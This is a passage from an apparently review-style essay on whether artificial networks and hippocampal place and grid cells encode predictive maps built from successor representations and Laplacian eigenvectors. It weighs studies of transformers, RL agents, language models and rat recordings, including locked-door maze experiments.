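The researchers fitted linear decoders to find out what the memory contained. Each decoder used the memory units at one moment to predict the distance and direction from the agent's current position to its position some number of steps earlier or later. They fitted the decoders on the first three quarters of each episode and tested them on the last quarter.

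Testing whether an agent's future positions can be decoded from its memory is close to testing whether the memory holds a predictive map. If x lists the agent's coordinates in every state and P is the transition matrix, the expected coordinates k steps later are Pᵏx, and the successor features of x are a discounted sum of such terms. If the memory held low-frequency eigenvectors, future positions should therefore be accurately decodable from it. But a memory that held only the agent's current position and heading would also allow good short-range predictions, and linear decoding can pick up a pattern however faint.

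In some experiments, Simmons-Edler and colleagues added a training objective that made the network report its position relative to where it started, which puts a position signal directly into its memory. When they removed the objective, performance fell in large arenas but not in small ones, and they attribute the fall to the network's inability to predict its position. So reward alone apparently didn't produce a good map in large arenas, where the agent most needed one.

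### What prediction adds to latent states

If reward is not enough, engineers can also train an agent to predict. *Predictive auxiliary objectives in deep RL mimic learning in the brain* (Fang and Stachenfeld, 2023) found that predictive objectives improved and stabilised learning, particularly in networks with limited resources. When the researchers compared changes in each part of their system with changes in brain recordings, the predictive model resembled the hippocampus, a brain area that contains place cells, and the network that processed the observations resembled visual cortex. This resemblance suggests that prediction shapes both systems, but identifying eigenvectors would require a match with the eigenvectors themselves.

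For latent states like Dreamer's, the closest evidence comes from Scardecchia and Yang (2026), in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*. They note that earlier Dreamer agents trained their encoder together with the dynamics model, which encourages predictable latent states, whereas Dreamer 4 trains its encoder separately and then freezes it. The usual objective for such encoders is reconstruction alone.

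In a simple experiment, each observation had 102 numbers. Two were a signal that moved with the agent's actions, and the other 100 were fresh random noise at every step. The noise has eigenvalue 0 because its present value doesn't help predict the next one, while the signal persists. Encoders compressed each observation to 100 numbers. Training only on reconstruction didn't favour the signal, since all 102 numbers varied by about the same amount. An encoder trained only on a temporal objective kept little except the signal, and its errors in reading the signal and predicting the next latent state were about a hundred times smaller than with reconstruction alone. Training on both objectives kept nearly all the detail and made the next latent state almost 50 times easier to predict than reconstruction alone did.

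Scardecchia and Yang adjusted a pre-trained image encoder on videos of robot arms. The temporal objectives that worked best produced latent states with fewer effective dimensions and weaker high-frequency components. This fits the idea that prediction removes unpredictable detail. However, "high-frequency" can describe fine detail in an image, or in a latent vector laid out like one, whereas a high-frequency eigenvector changes quickly along the environment's transitions. A slow-moving object can have fine detail, so weakening one kind of frequency needn't weaken the other.

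### A transformer that finds shortest paths

A transformer reads a sequence of symbols and gives each one a vector of activations, which it updates layer by layer. In each layer, components called attention heads add information from earlier positions. In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained small two-layer transformers to find shortest paths through graphs of 3 to 10 nodes. The input listed a graph's links, then a start and a destination, and the networks had to output the nodes of a shortest path one at a time. They were tested only on graphs that weren't in the training data, and the node labels and the order of the links were shuffled so that the networks couldn't rely on either. The paper's best-known result is a correlation of 0.92 with Laplacian eigenvectors.

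Those eigenvectors come from the line graph, which has one node for every link in the original graph and connects two nodes if their links share an endpoint. This suits the input format, because the network forms a vector for each link. Cohen and colleagues took these vectors after the first layer, reduced them to four principal components, and measured the distance between every pair of links. They then measured the same distances using the four smoothest non-constant eigenvectors of the line graph's normalised Laplacian. The correlation between the two sets of distances was 0.92 in a network with four attention heads per layer.

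They also found heads in the second layer that attend to links at the current node, and others that attend to links at the destination. From these observations they built an algorithm, Spectral Line Navigation:

1. Compute the smoothest non-constant eigenvectors of the line graph, and use each link's entries as its coordinates.
2. Collect the links at the current node and the links at the destination.
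3. Measure the distance from each link in the first group to each link in the second.
4. Cross the current node's link that is nearest to any link at the destination.
5. Repeat from the new node until the path reaches the destination.

For example, take five nodes with links A–B, B–E, B–C and C–D, and suppose the path has to go from B to D. The smoothest non-constant eigenvector gives the links these coordinates:

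| link | coordinate | distance to C–D |
|---|---|---|
| A–B | −0.44 | 1.17 |
| B–E | −0.44 | 1.17 |
| B–C | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| C–D | 0.73 | 0 |

At B, the algorithm can choose from the first three links. B–C is nearest to C–D, so it moves to C. There it chooses C–D, which is at distance 0 from itself, and reaches D. It never searches the graph for a route, because the eigenvector already contains enough information about the overall layout.

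Spectral Line Navigation found a shortest path in 99.32% of test cases, and the network did so in 99.42%. This match is weak evidence that the network runs the algorithm, because both are almost always right, though Cohen and colleagues come close to saying that it does. Breadth-first search, a standard algorithm that explores outwards from the start, solves every case, so its accuracy also differs from the network's by less than one percentage point. Checking whether the network and Spectral Line Navigation make the same mistakes would be more informative.

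The researchers also used the correct answers, which the network didn't have, to choose how many eigenvectors the algorithm needed for each graph. One was enough for about 80% of graphs, and for the others they increased the number until the algorithm found a shortest path. The 99.32% therefore measures how often some number of eigenvectors works. Finding that number by checking against the answer is easier than choosing it without knowing the answer.

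The correlation has a similar weakness, because many measures of distance on a small graph resemble one another. In the five-node example, counting the steps between links gives distances that correlate at 0.80 with those from the eigenvector. A network that estimated step counts in some other way could therefore also score highly. Cohen and colleagues also chose four eigenvectors and four principal components because that combination matched best. In a network with eight heads, the best combination used seven eigenvectors and 20 principal components, and its cosine similarity was lower, at 0.826 compared with 0.91 to 0.93 for the other networks.

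They made one falsifiable prediction, that a network would need more than 45 dimensions to represent the line graph of a 10-node graph, which has up to 45 links. Networks with 64 dimensions learned the task, but one with 32 learned it only when the graphs had at most 25 links. However, any method that gives each link its own direction would need as many dimensions, while storing four coordinates per link would need far fewer.

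The best way to settle the matter would be to intervene by moving one link's vector along the matching directions until it was nearest to the destination's links, then checking whether the network chose that link. For now, the study shows that the network's distances follow the layout of graphs it was not trained on, which is impressive for such a small network. It is much less certain whether the network computes eigenvectors or some other measure of distance.

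### Graphs learned from a prompt

Large language models can infer the layout of a graph without any training on it. In an experiment by Core Francisco Park and colleagues, a random walker moves around a grid with an ordinary word at each position, and the model reads the list of words visited. Once the list is long enough, the model's activations for the words form a grid. The words' meanings don't reflect the grid, so similarity between the inputs, the most obvious source of misleading smoothness, can't explain the result.

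Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025) explain the grid mathematically in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*. They assume that attention in each layer mixes a word's vector with those of the same word, its neighbours on the graph, all words, and the first symbol in the list. Mixing a word with its neighbours works much like multiplying by P. If a layer gives weight ρ_A to the word itself and ρ_B to its neighbours, a pattern with eigenvalue λ keeps a fraction ρ_A + ρ_Bλ of its strength.

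Suppose both weights are ½ and the graph is the four-room corridor. In each layer, the end-to-end pattern keeps 0.85 of its strength, and the pattern that contrasts the ends with the middle keeps 0.5. If they start out equally strong, the first is about 210 times stronger after ten layers. Yang and colleagues prove that high-frequency patterns vanish relative to low-frequency ones as the list gets longer and the network gets deeper. This holds even with nonlinear steps between the attention layers, provided these steps don't amplify the high-frequency patterns too much. They don't derive the form of attention from training, but they found that this form accounts for over 70% of the attention connections in real models.

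Their theory also distinguishes the original graph from a reweighted one. A random walker visits the edges of the grid less often than the middle, which changes the weights of the links that affect the model. The reweighted graph's eigenvectors form a grid slightly squashed near its edges, while the original graph's eigenvectors form a more regular one. When Yang and colleagues plotted the first two principal components of activations in Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, the grid was squashed as they had predicted. They rotated the eigenvectors slightly before comparing the plots, which is legitimate because the two smoothest patterns on a square grid have the same eigenvalue.

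This is the most specific support for eigenvectors in a large trained network. The mathematics predicts them and explains how they arise, and smoothness alone would not easily explain the distortion. It's less clear what the model does with them. In another test, the researchers replaced 1% of the walker's moves with jumps to random words, and with a long enough list the model stopped predicting such jumps. They attribute this to the loss of high-frequency patterns, but a model that only counted which words most often followed each word would also ignore rare jumps.

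The way a prompt presents a graph can also affect a model's activations. Halvagal and colleagues described their maze in text to Qwen2.5-72B, another open language model. States with the same best action had similar activations no matter how the maze was described. Equivalent states had more similar activations than other states at the same depth in the maze only when the prompt drew the maze as a tree, not when it listed the same links. Eigenvectors that match the activations well for one prompt may therefore not match them as well for another prompt with the same information.

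### Graphs stored in the weights

Agents usually learn an environment over many episodes and store what they learn in their weights. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of memory in networks trained to memorise the links of one fixed graph. The graph is star-shaped, with many arms of equal length leading out from a central node. During training, the network receives a node and has to output one of its neighbours.

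Nodes in the same arm of the graph ended up with similar vectors, even when the network trained only on individual links. The researchers call this geometric memory. The network could instead have stored the links as a lookup table, with an unrelated vector for each node and a weight matrix recording which pairs are linked. In small graphs, gradient descent could learn such a table in two steps, while the geometric arrangement took about 100, so ease of learning doesn't explain the geometric arrangement.

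This memory is useful for finding paths. In the hardest test, the network was given the tip of an arm and had to name the first node on the way there from the centre. With a lookup table, it would have to trace as many as ten links back from the tip. With geometric memory, it only has to pick the central node's neighbour whose vector is most like the tip's. After training on links and on 75% of the arms, networks named the first node for the remaining arms with up to 100% accuracy, on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes. When the researchers froze the node vectors so that they couldn't form such a geometric arrangement, the networks failed at this kind of task, so they probably use the arrangement.

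But clustering by arm isn't specific evidence for eigenvectors. For a star with d arms, the d − 1 smoothest non-constant eigenvectors share the same eigenvalue. Each is 0 at the centre, and along each arm it is either 0 throughout or keeps the same sign, so together they separate the arms. A network that gave each arm an arbitrary label would separate them equally well.

The match with eigenvectors is much closer in Node2Vec, a simpler network with no layers between its input and output vectors. On several small graphs, its vectors came to span only a few of the smoothest eigenvectors. On a ring and a grid, it used just two dimensions, although it had 100 available, more than the number of nodes. Theories of such networks usually attribute this outcome to a shortage of dimensions, a penalty on large weights, or training on steps longer than one link, but none of these applied here. The transformers'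 vectors looked similar but less tidy. Noroozizadeh and colleagues conjecture that transformers combine the same eigenvectors with some lookup-table memory, but they have not proved it.

Some networks also learned alternating patterns, which put linked nodes far apart and nodes two steps apart close together. The network scores a pair of nodes by how well their vectors match, so smooth patterns alone tend to wrongly score a node as its own neighbour in a graph without self-links. Alternating patterns with negative weights correct this. When the researchers added a link from each node to itself, the alternating patterns usually disappeared. Self-predictive learning has a related ambiguity because it ranks eigenvectors by the absolute value of their eigenvalues, ignoring their sign. Comparing a network only with the smoothest eigenvectors could therefore underestimate how much of the graph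 it has stored.

### Maps that follow something else

Other networks have accurate maps whose organisation does not seem to come from eigenvectors. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) describes small transformers that predicted the moves of a walker on a grid. In the simplest version, the walker takes 20 steps and must end where it began. Its position and the number of steps taken are enough to predict its remaining moves as accurately as possible.

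Three quantities explained 86% to 99% of the variance in the activations after the first attention layer: the walker's average displacement per step in each of two directions, and the logarithm of the number of steps. The network computed the average displacement by weighting all the moves so far nearly equally.

In the simplest version, a coordinate is an eigenvector. With τ steps left, the walker's expected next x-coordinate is (1 − 1/τ)x, so each step only rescales the pattern, by a factor of 0.92 when 12 steps are left. The result is therefore consistent with eigenvectors, but an ordinary record of position would look the same. The other versions are more informative. In one, the walker could end at either of two points, so the coordinate that separates them is no longer an eigenvector. In another, obstacles blocked some squares. The activations after attention were still very similar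 across the well-trained networks, with a CKA of 0.95 to 0.97, and diverged only in later layers.

If each network had followed the eigenvectors of its own walk, the differences would probably have appeared earlier, although similar walks can have similar smooth eigenvectors. Averaging the moves is a simpler explanation for the similarity, because it gives the position regardless of the endpoint or obstacles. Sixty recurrent networks predicted equally well, but the same three quantities explained only part of the variance in their activations. So principal components can miss a map that a recurrent agent needs for its predictions.

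There is stronger causal evidence of a map in TaxiGPT, the network trained on taxi rides through Manhattan. Beckmann and colleagues edited its activations to replace the taxi's current intersection with one next to the destination. In 93% of 200 test cases, the network then chose the move that would reach the destination from the new intersection. It never chose that move without the edit, and chose it in only 8% of cases when the edit used random intersections. The network also represents streets. A linear decoder identified the intersection that a move would lead to for 89.2% of the moves they tested.

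Low-frequency eigenvectors give similar values to intersections that are close together on the street network, but TaxiGPT's activations group intersections mainly by which moves are legal there. Beckmann and colleagues sorted the intersections' activation vectors into 104 clusters and compared these with groupings by legal moves and by location, using a score that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. The score was 0.574 for legal moves and 0.192 for location. Two distant intersections with the same legal moves can therefore have more similar vectors than two neighbouring intersections with different legal moves. This helps the network avoid illegal moves when it confuses one intersection with another.

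The vectors also encode location, but less prominently. Among intersections with the same legal moves, nearby ones had somewhat more similar vectors than distant ones. A linear decoder could also predict latitude and longitude for intersections it hadn't trained on, with an R² of 0.988. The same method applied to an untrained network reached 0.534 for latitude and 0.474 for longitude, about half the trained network's score.

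The training data mattered most. Beckmann and colleagues compared two networks with the same architecture, one trained on random walks and the other on noisy shortest paths.

| training data | intersections decoded with at least 90% accuracy | next intersections recovered | error when steering by the goal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| random walks | 99.6% | 89.2% | 18.1° |
| noisy shortest paths | 17.1% | 12.2% | 23.2° |

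Both networks represented the direction of the goal, but only the one trained on random walks had a reliable map of the streets. Trained agents tend to head for their goals, so their experience may look more like shortest paths than random walks. Training networks to predict the next latent state could help. In two smaller networks trained on random walks, adding this objective raised the recovery rate for next intersections from 81.9% to 94.8%.

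## Place cells as a map of expected future positions

Animals also learn their surroundings by moving through them, and neuroscientists have asked whether the place cells of the hippocampus form the same kind of map. Each place cell fires mostly when the animal is in one area, called the cell's place field. On the traditional view, place cells form a geometric map in which each cell marks a location.

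Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman proposed in *Design Principles of the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* (2014) that place cells encode where the animal is likely to go rather than where it is, and developed the idea in *The hippocampus as a predictive map* (2017). Under this hypothesis, each cell stands for one state s′. When the animal is in state s, the cell's firing rate is proportional to M(s, s′), the SR's entry for future visits to s′. The activity of all the cells at one position is therefore a row of M, and the place field of one cell is a column. If P has a full set of eigenvectors, this activity is a combination of them, with the most weight on the smooth ones. Stachenfeld and colleagues' proposal that grid cells encode the eigenvectors themselves is a separate claim with its own evidence.

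### Where the two kinds of map differ

In an open room, an animal that wanders at random soon revisits nearby places and takes longer to reach distant ones. A column of the SR is then a round bump, like the field of a cell whose firing falls off with distance. To find conditions in which the two differ, Stachenfeld and colleagues compared the SR with a map based on straight-line distance and one based on path length around obstacles.

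| situation | straight-line distance | path length | SR |
|---|---|---|---|
| wall across a room | field extends through the wall | field stops at the wall | field stops at the wall |
| repeated travel in one direction | no skew | no skew | field stretches backwards |
| new reward | no change | no change | fields change as behaviour changes |
| door locked without a visible change | no change | field changes | field changes |

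The four-room corridor shows the backward stretch. With γ = 0.9, the cell for room 3 has the column 1.87, 2.29, 3.21, 2.63 under the random walk. If the walker always steps right, the column becomes 0.81, 0.90, 1, 0. The cell fires before the walker reaches room 3 and stops once the walker leaves, because a walker in room 4 never comes back.

### Findings that the hypothesis was built to explain

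Mehta and colleagues found in the 1990s that rats' place fields stretch backwards when the rats run repeatedly in one direction along a track. Alvernhe and colleagues put barriers in a maze to make rats take a detour, and the fields near the barrier changed more than those far from it. Stachenfeld and colleagues reproduced both results in simulation. In the SR, the discount factor keeps the effect of a barrier local, since a blocked path has little effect on predictions made far from it.

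The evidence on rewards is more mixed. Hollup and colleagues trained rats to swim in one direction around a ring-shaped pool until they reached a hidden platform. The segment with the platform contained the most place-field centres, and the segment just before it contained the second most. The SR can produce this pattern because an animal that lingers at the platform makes many visits there. But it also predicts larger fields near the platform, whereas Hollup and colleagues found fields of roughly the same size everywhere. In the 2014 simulations, the clustering appeared only for certain choices of baseline firing rate.

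The crowding may have a simpler cause. Kuniyoshi and Yamazaki (2026), in *A predictive map learned from diverse entorhinal inputs*, point out that earlier SR models start from place fields spread evenly over the environment. When they added input signals for rewards and objects, modelled on recordings from a neighbouring brain area, place fields gathered around both. If the brain works this way, the crowding comes at least partly from the place cells' inputs and not from prediction.

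The hypothesis also applies to non-spatial sequences. In a study by Schapiro and colleagues, people viewed abstract images in an order set by a random walk on a graph with several clusters of densely linked nodes. Brain scans showed more similar hippocampal activity for images in the same cluster, as expected if images with similar successors have similar representations.

One equation accounts for an impressive range of results, but Stachenfeld and colleagues knew these results when they ran their simulations, and they could choose the policy, the discount factor and the firing threshold. Later tests are therefore stronger evidence. *Human hippocampal and entorhinal neurons encode the temporal structure of experience* (2024) recorded single neurons in people learning a set of stimuli arranged as a pyramid-shaped graph. Paths from an outer node of the pyramid lead in only one general direction,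 so the SR predicts elongated fields for neurons that prefer outer nodes. These neurons' responses fitted the prediction in three of the four stages tested.

### Rats that knew which doors were locked

*Hippocampal place cells encode global location but not connectivity* (Duvelle, Grieves and colleagues, 2021) reports the most direct test of the hypothesis, and the result went against it. The experiment changed only whether a door would open. A barrier like the one in the detour experiment also changes the shape of the space and how rats run through it, and either change could alter place fields without any prediction.

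The researchers arranged four identical boxes, each 60 cm square, in a two-by-two block and joined them with saloon-type doors that the rats could push. They locked doors with small metal locks that fit into a slot at the top, so a locked door looked and felt like any other until a rat tried it. A bell and some food drew the rat to one box, where it foraged for at least 30 seconds before the next bell. Each recording day had five sessions, averaging 23 minutes each. All doors were open in the first two sessions and the last. In the third and fourth, the researchers either locked one door in both directions or made every door one-way.

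The SR makes clear predictions for this maze. Call the boxes A, B, C and D, in order around the block. Suppose that at each step the rat pushes one of the two doors of its box at random, and stays put if the door is locked. Locking the door between A and B turns the ring into the four-room corridor, with A and B at its ends. With γ = 0.9, the cell for box A should fire at these rates:

| rat is in | all doors open | A–B door locked | one-way doors (A to B to C to D to A) |
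|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.13 | 3.97 | 3.29 |
| B | 2.37 | 1.53 | 1.80 |
| C | 2.13 | 1.87 | 2.21 |
| D | 2.37 | 2.63 | 2.70 |

With all the doors open, B and D predict a visit to A equally well. Either kind of lock should make the cell fire less in B and more in D.

The five rats quickly learned which doors were locked. They pushed less on those doors within the first quarter of a session and avoided them for a while even after the researchers had unlocked them. But locking the doors had no detectable effect on the rats' place cells. Duvelle and colleagues recorded 261 place cells in the experiments with one locked door and 161 in those with one-way doors. The firing maps changed no more when the doors locked than they had between the two open sessions, and the same was true within 25 cm of the doors. The number and size of the fields, their firing rates and how far they extended through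 doorways also stayed the same.

Only 13 of the 261 cells (5%) changed in a way that might reflect the locked door, and at least as many had changed between the two open sessions, when there was no locked door to respond to. Of the 56 cells with a field near the locked door, three changed. Poor recordings can't explain this, because the researchers could use maps from an open session to decode which quarter of which box the rat was in, and the decoding worked about as well after a door had been locked. So the cells carried accurate information about position, but their firing maps did not reflect everything the rats knew about the maze.

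This result also counts against the path-length map, because a locked door lengthens the path between two boxes. Of the three maps, only the one based on straight-line distance predicts no change.

### Can the hypothesis survive?

One possible reply is that place cells learn more slowly than the rats did. An SR learned from experience changes only gradually, so *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure* (2023) instead uses a representation that can incorporate a new barrier at once. But Duvelle and colleagues note that the SR had been used to explain changes that occurred over a similar length of time in the detour experiment. And if place cells in this area do learn more slowly, something else in the brain must have guided the rats around the locked doors in the meantime.

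Another reply concerns the policy of the rats, which spent most of their time foraging inside a box. The main analyses used only those periods, to keep behaviour comparable. An SR averages over everything the animal does from a given position, so if a rat near a door usually stays in its box, locking the door barely changes the average. Duvelle and colleagues suggest that the SR might fit better when animals repeat the same routes.

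I find this the most plausible defence of the SR as a description of these cells, though it has a cost.

The table is calculated for a long horizon, at which the cell for box A would fire at about three quarters of its peak rate in the boxes next door, even with every door open. But most real place fields near a door stopped at the door whether or not it would open. To fit this result, the horizon must be short, perhaps a second or so. Over a second, the SR of a foraging rat is almost indistinguishable from an ordinary map of position, so this defence removes most of what made the hypothesis different.

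Connectivity might also be stored elsewhere. The recordings came from CA1, a subregion of the hippocampus, and Duvelle and colleagues list CA3 (another subregion), the subiculum, the entorhinal cortex and the prefrontal cortex as candidates. Or connectivity might be stored in the order in which cells fire. During pauses, place cells often fire in rapid sequences, called replay, that trace a path through places where the animal isn't. Widloski and Foster (2022), in *Flexible rerouting of hippocampal replay sequences around changing barriers*, found that these sequences changed course around moved barriers, although the place fields did not remap globally.

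In *Constructing future behavior in the hippocampal formation through composition and replay*, Bakermans, Warren and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the four-box recordings to look for replay. Too few cells were active at once to decode whole sequences, so the researchers counted the spikes each cell fired outside its place fields while the rat sat at a locked door. Cells with such spikes were more likely to gain a new place field afterwards. The researchers call this result suggestive, and it supports a different theory from the SR. In their theory, the hippocampus assembles a map from reusable parts such as walls and rewards, so it doesn't have to learn each transition by experience.

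### A better fit in the subiculum

The subiculum receives the output of CA1 and passes it on to much of the brain. Some of its cells fire along walls and others in corners. Bennett, de Cothi and colleagues argue in *Subicular spatial codes arise from predictive mapping* (2026) that both patterns arise from predicting the animal's future positions. Rats and mice tend to run along walls and pause in corners, so an animal in one corner is likely to be in the next one soon.

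They simulated place cells, then computed successor features from them along paths taken by real rats and mice. To compare these with recordings, they divided each cell's firing map into nine squares, correlated every square with every other, and averaged the results over cells. The scores below are correlations between the model's resulting patterns and the brain's.

| model | subiculum | CA1 |
|---|---|---|
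| successor features, real paths | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| successor features, random walk | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| simulated place cells, no prediction | 0.79 | 0.81 |

Successor features from real paths fitted significantly better than either alternative in the subiculum, but the differences between the models weren't significant in CA1. The random-walk comparison is more informative because both versions predict the future and differ only in the behaviour, but its margin is small, at 0.04.

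The best-fitting discount factor γ also differed between the regions: it was 0.9 for CA1 and 0.995 for the subiculum. The simulations used about ten steps a second, so γ corresponds to a horizon of −0.1/ln γ seconds, or about 1 second for CA1 and 20 seconds for the subiculum. A one-second horizon is consistent with the fields that stopped at the doors in the four-box maze.

Other comparisons also suggest that subicular cells resemble successor features. Bennett and colleagues classified 41% of subicular cells as boundary cells, against 36% of the successor features and 24% of the simulated place cells. In a square box, 7% of subicular cells and 5% of successor features counted as corner cells, but none of the simulated place cells did. Subicular fields near walls also shifted against the animal's main running direction, with a correlation of −0.22 across 147 cells. The correlation in CA1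 was −0.11 across 105 cells, which isn't significant, but the two correlations are too close to show that the regions differ.

None of these experiments changed the environment's connectivity, for example by locking a door. The SR fits the subiculum better in boxes whose layout stays the same, where wall-running shapes both the data and the model. It is still unknown whether subicular cells would respond to a change in connectivity that did not affect CA1 cells, and Bennett and colleagues leave open how the subiculum updates when behaviour changes.

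### Exploring before there is a reward

Behavioural experiments can also test whether animals' maps depend on their policy. In latent learning, an animal that has explored a maze without reward later learns to find food there faster than a newcomer. Karn and Munn found that rats did best if each unrewarded trial had ended at the spot where food would later appear. Rats that had explored for as long but left the maze from arbitrary places did less well, though still better than rats with no experience of the maze.

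An SR should show this difference, because ending trials at the goal makes the goal a more common successor. Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026), in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, trained agents for 50 trials without reward and then 50 with it, in an open grid and in a maze based on one that the psychologist Edward Tolman used. Like the rats, the agents that learned successor features did best after exploration that ended at the future goal. The kind of exploration made no such difference for a comparison agent that learned from a stored model of the environment.

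The two agents also differed after exploring the maze with one-way doors in place. The successor agent later mastered the maze without the doors, within a limit of 500 steps per trial, while the comparison agent did not benefit from having explored with them.

The match with the rats is only qualitative, and a difference in how the agents were trained weakens it. When exploration trials ended at a fixed place, Menezes and colleagues replayed extra transitions from that place to itself to imitate the time rats spent confined there, but they did not do this for agents that explored freely. The two groups therefore differed in more than their paths, and without the extra transitions the agents failed to learn the task. The simulations show that an SR can account for the effect of exploration, but another kind of learner that gave extra weight to the last place in each trial might too.

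### Locking a door for an artificial agent

Most of the evidence for the predictive map comes from environments where position, appearance and connectivity vary together. The hypothesis performed worst when Duvelle and colleagues separated them. One way to separate them for artificial networks is to compare agents trained in mazes that look identical but have either working or locked doors. Locking a door after training, without changing what the agent sees, would be closer to the rat experiment.

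The agent must be able to find out that the door is locked. A network with fixed weights and no memory gives the same activations for the same image whether or not the door is locked, so the test would always give a null result. The test needs an agent that either has a memory and has just tried the door, or continues to train after the change. As with the rats, the researcher should first check that the agent's behaviour has adapted, for example that it takes the detour without trying the door again.

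Two runs with the door open show how much the activations drift without any change in the links, which matters especially if training continues. The researcher can then compare activations before and after the door is locked, matching positions and recent movements. For any chosen policy and discount factor, the SR gives the expected change at each position. Researchers should compute this in advance, because the change may be too small to detect if the horizon is short or the door is rarely used. Locking a door on a busy route is a better test if it forces a long detour.

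Unlike a neuroscientist, the researcher can record every unit in the network. If the agent avoids the locked door but one layer doesn't change, the information must be in another layer, in the agent's memory, or in a search it runs when choosing an action. The researcher can inspect all of these.

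## Grid cells as eigenvectors of the predictive map

If place cells encode the successor representation, their activity at any position combines many eigenvectors. Stachenfeld and colleagues proposed that grid cells, another kind of neuron, encode the eigenvectors individually. This claim seems easier to check, because an experimenter can compare a plot of where one cell fires with a calculated eigenvector. Some of the pairs look strikingly alike, but the resemblance has been poor evidence of whether the hypothesis is right.

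### Four findings about grid cells

Grid cells are in the medial entorhinal cortex, which exchanges signals with the hippocampus. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, review two decades of theories about them and list four findings that a theory should explain:

1. A grid cell fires at many places in a room, and these places form a hexagonal lattice, in which each firing field has six equally distant neighbours.
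2. Grid cells come in modules. All the cells in a module have the same lattice, with the same spacing and orientation, but each cell's lattice is shifted. Together the shifts cover the whole room.
3. An animal has a handful of modules, each with its own lattice.
4. Alongside these cells are conjunctive cells, which fire on a lattice only when the animal faces a particular direction.

Stachenfeld and colleagues hypothesize that a grid cell's firing map is one eigenvector of the SR, with the negative entries set to zero because a neuron can't fire at a negative rate. They suggest that rebuilding the SR from its low-frequency eigenvectors would filter noise out of an unfinished estimate, and that the boundaries between positive and negative entries could mark good subgoals because they tend to fall at doorways.

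### Why a rectangular room gives products of cosines

The entries of the end-to-end pattern in the four-room corridor are cosines of evenly spaced angles, from cos(π/8) = 0.92 to cos(7π/8) = −0.92. A corridor of L rooms has the eigenvectors cos(πm(x − ½)/L), where x is the room's number and m runs from 0 to L − 1. In a room of L by W squares, where the walker steps in one of four directions at random, the eigenvectors are products of two such patterns:

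cos(πm(x − ½)/L) · cos(πn(y − ½)/W),

with eigenvalue ½cos(πm/L) + ½cos(πn/W).

These products repeat across the room, as the firing fields of grid cells do, but their pattern depends on m and n. If n = 0, the pattern is a set of stripes. If m and n are both small, it is a few large blobs. In a square room with m = n, the peaks form a square lattice.

The pattern looks most like a grid cell's when n is about √3 times m, for example m = 4 and n = 7 in a square room. The peaks then lie almost exactly on a hexagonal lattice, but each field is 1.75 times as long as it is wide. A product of two cosines is the sum of two sets of parallel stripes, which here cross at about 60°. A perfect hexagonal grid needs a third set at 60° to both. Without it, the pattern still has a correlation of about 0.82 with the perfect grid (before setting negative values to zero in either), so it's easy to mistake one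 for the other.

The missing stripes are also an eigenvector, with m = 8 and n = 0, and their eigenvalue is almost the same. Adding them would give a nearly perfect grid, but the hypothesis doesn't explain why the brain would use that sum rather than any other.

### Grids that depend on the walls

The best evidence for the hypothesis is that grids change with the shape of the environment, as eigenvectors do. Krupic and colleagues recorded grid cells in a square box and in a trapezoid. The grid pattern differed more between the two halves of the trapezoid than between the two halves of the square. Stachenfeld and colleagues found the same difference in simulated eigenvectors.

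De Cothi and Barry (2020), in *Neurobiological successor features for spatial navigation*, measured the effect in a more realistic model. They replaced the table of states with simulated boundary vector cells, neurons that fire when there is a wall at a certain distance and direction, and computed eigenvectors from the cells' successor features. The layout of the patterns had an average correlation of 0.68 between the two halves of a square, but only 0.47 between the halves of a trapezoid. The simulated grids were also much less regular at the trapezoid's narrow end, as they are in rats.

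Walls affect a grid's orientation too. In a square box, rows of firing fields tend to follow a wall, and they turn with the box when an experimenter rotates it. But Jeffery (2015), in *Distorting the metric fabric of the cognitive map*, points out that the rows are tilted from the wall by 7 to 9 degrees, and that the tilt develops with experience. The eigenvectors of a square, which are products of cosines, line up exactly with the walls, so they explain the alignment but not the tilt. Jeffery suggests that boundaries push or pull on a grid that is fixed to a few points in the room.

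In a hairpin maze, a corridor folded into parallel arms, a grid cell's firing pattern breaks into fragments that repeat in every other arm. The eigenvectors in both simulations do the same. However, the rat also runs in the same direction in every other arm, so a position signal that resets at each turn might produce the repetition as well.

### Two rooms that become one map

Carpenter, Manson and colleagues (2015), in *Grid Cells Form a Global Representation of Connected Environments*, tested what happens to grid cells as an animal gradually learns how two places connect. They built two identical compartments, 90 cm square, joined by a corridor, and recorded 85 grid cells while eight rats foraged there for up to 20 sessions. Between the two trials of each session, the researchers swapped the compartments so that the rats couldn't use a smell or scratch to work out which side they were on.

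At first, each cell had the same firing pattern in both compartments. The two patterns grew less alike over the sessions, and by the last five sessions a single grid spanning both compartments fitted the recordings better than chance. The change seemed gradual, as it would be if the cells were slowly learning a larger map.

Stachenfeld and colleagues simulated this by fitting eigenvectors first to each room separately and then to the whole environment. The patterns in the two rooms became less alike, as in the rats. The patterns for the whole environment were also less regular than those for a single room, which Stachenfeld and colleagues say explains a loss of regularity in the recordings. Carpenter and colleagues instead report that the grids were less regular in the compartments than in an ordinary square box in the early sessions, and that this difference disappeared with experience.

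Carpenter and colleagues explain their result by path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's movements. If errors accumulate on the way from one compartment to the other, the single map should be most accurate near the corridor. It was, although the statistical evidence was modest. Path integration should also produce a grid that continues from one compartment to the other according to position on a map, whereas the SR's eigenvectors depend on the route through the corridor. Fitting both kinds of pattern to the same recordings would be a fairer test than showing that either roughly resembles them.

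A simulation without the SR can reproduce much of the same evidence. Jayakumar, Narayanamurthy and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling the Effect of Environmental Geometries on Grid Cell Representations*, simulated neurons that add up an animal's movements and a network that learns the principal components of their activity. The network's grids depended on the shape of the environment, and in two connected rooms they changed from repeated patterns to a single map. The walls affected the grids only by constraining the animal's path. The principal components are also eigenvectors, but of the activity's covariance matrix, so the experiments on room shape may support eigenvectors in general rather than the SR's in particular.

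### How hexagonal the eigenvectors are

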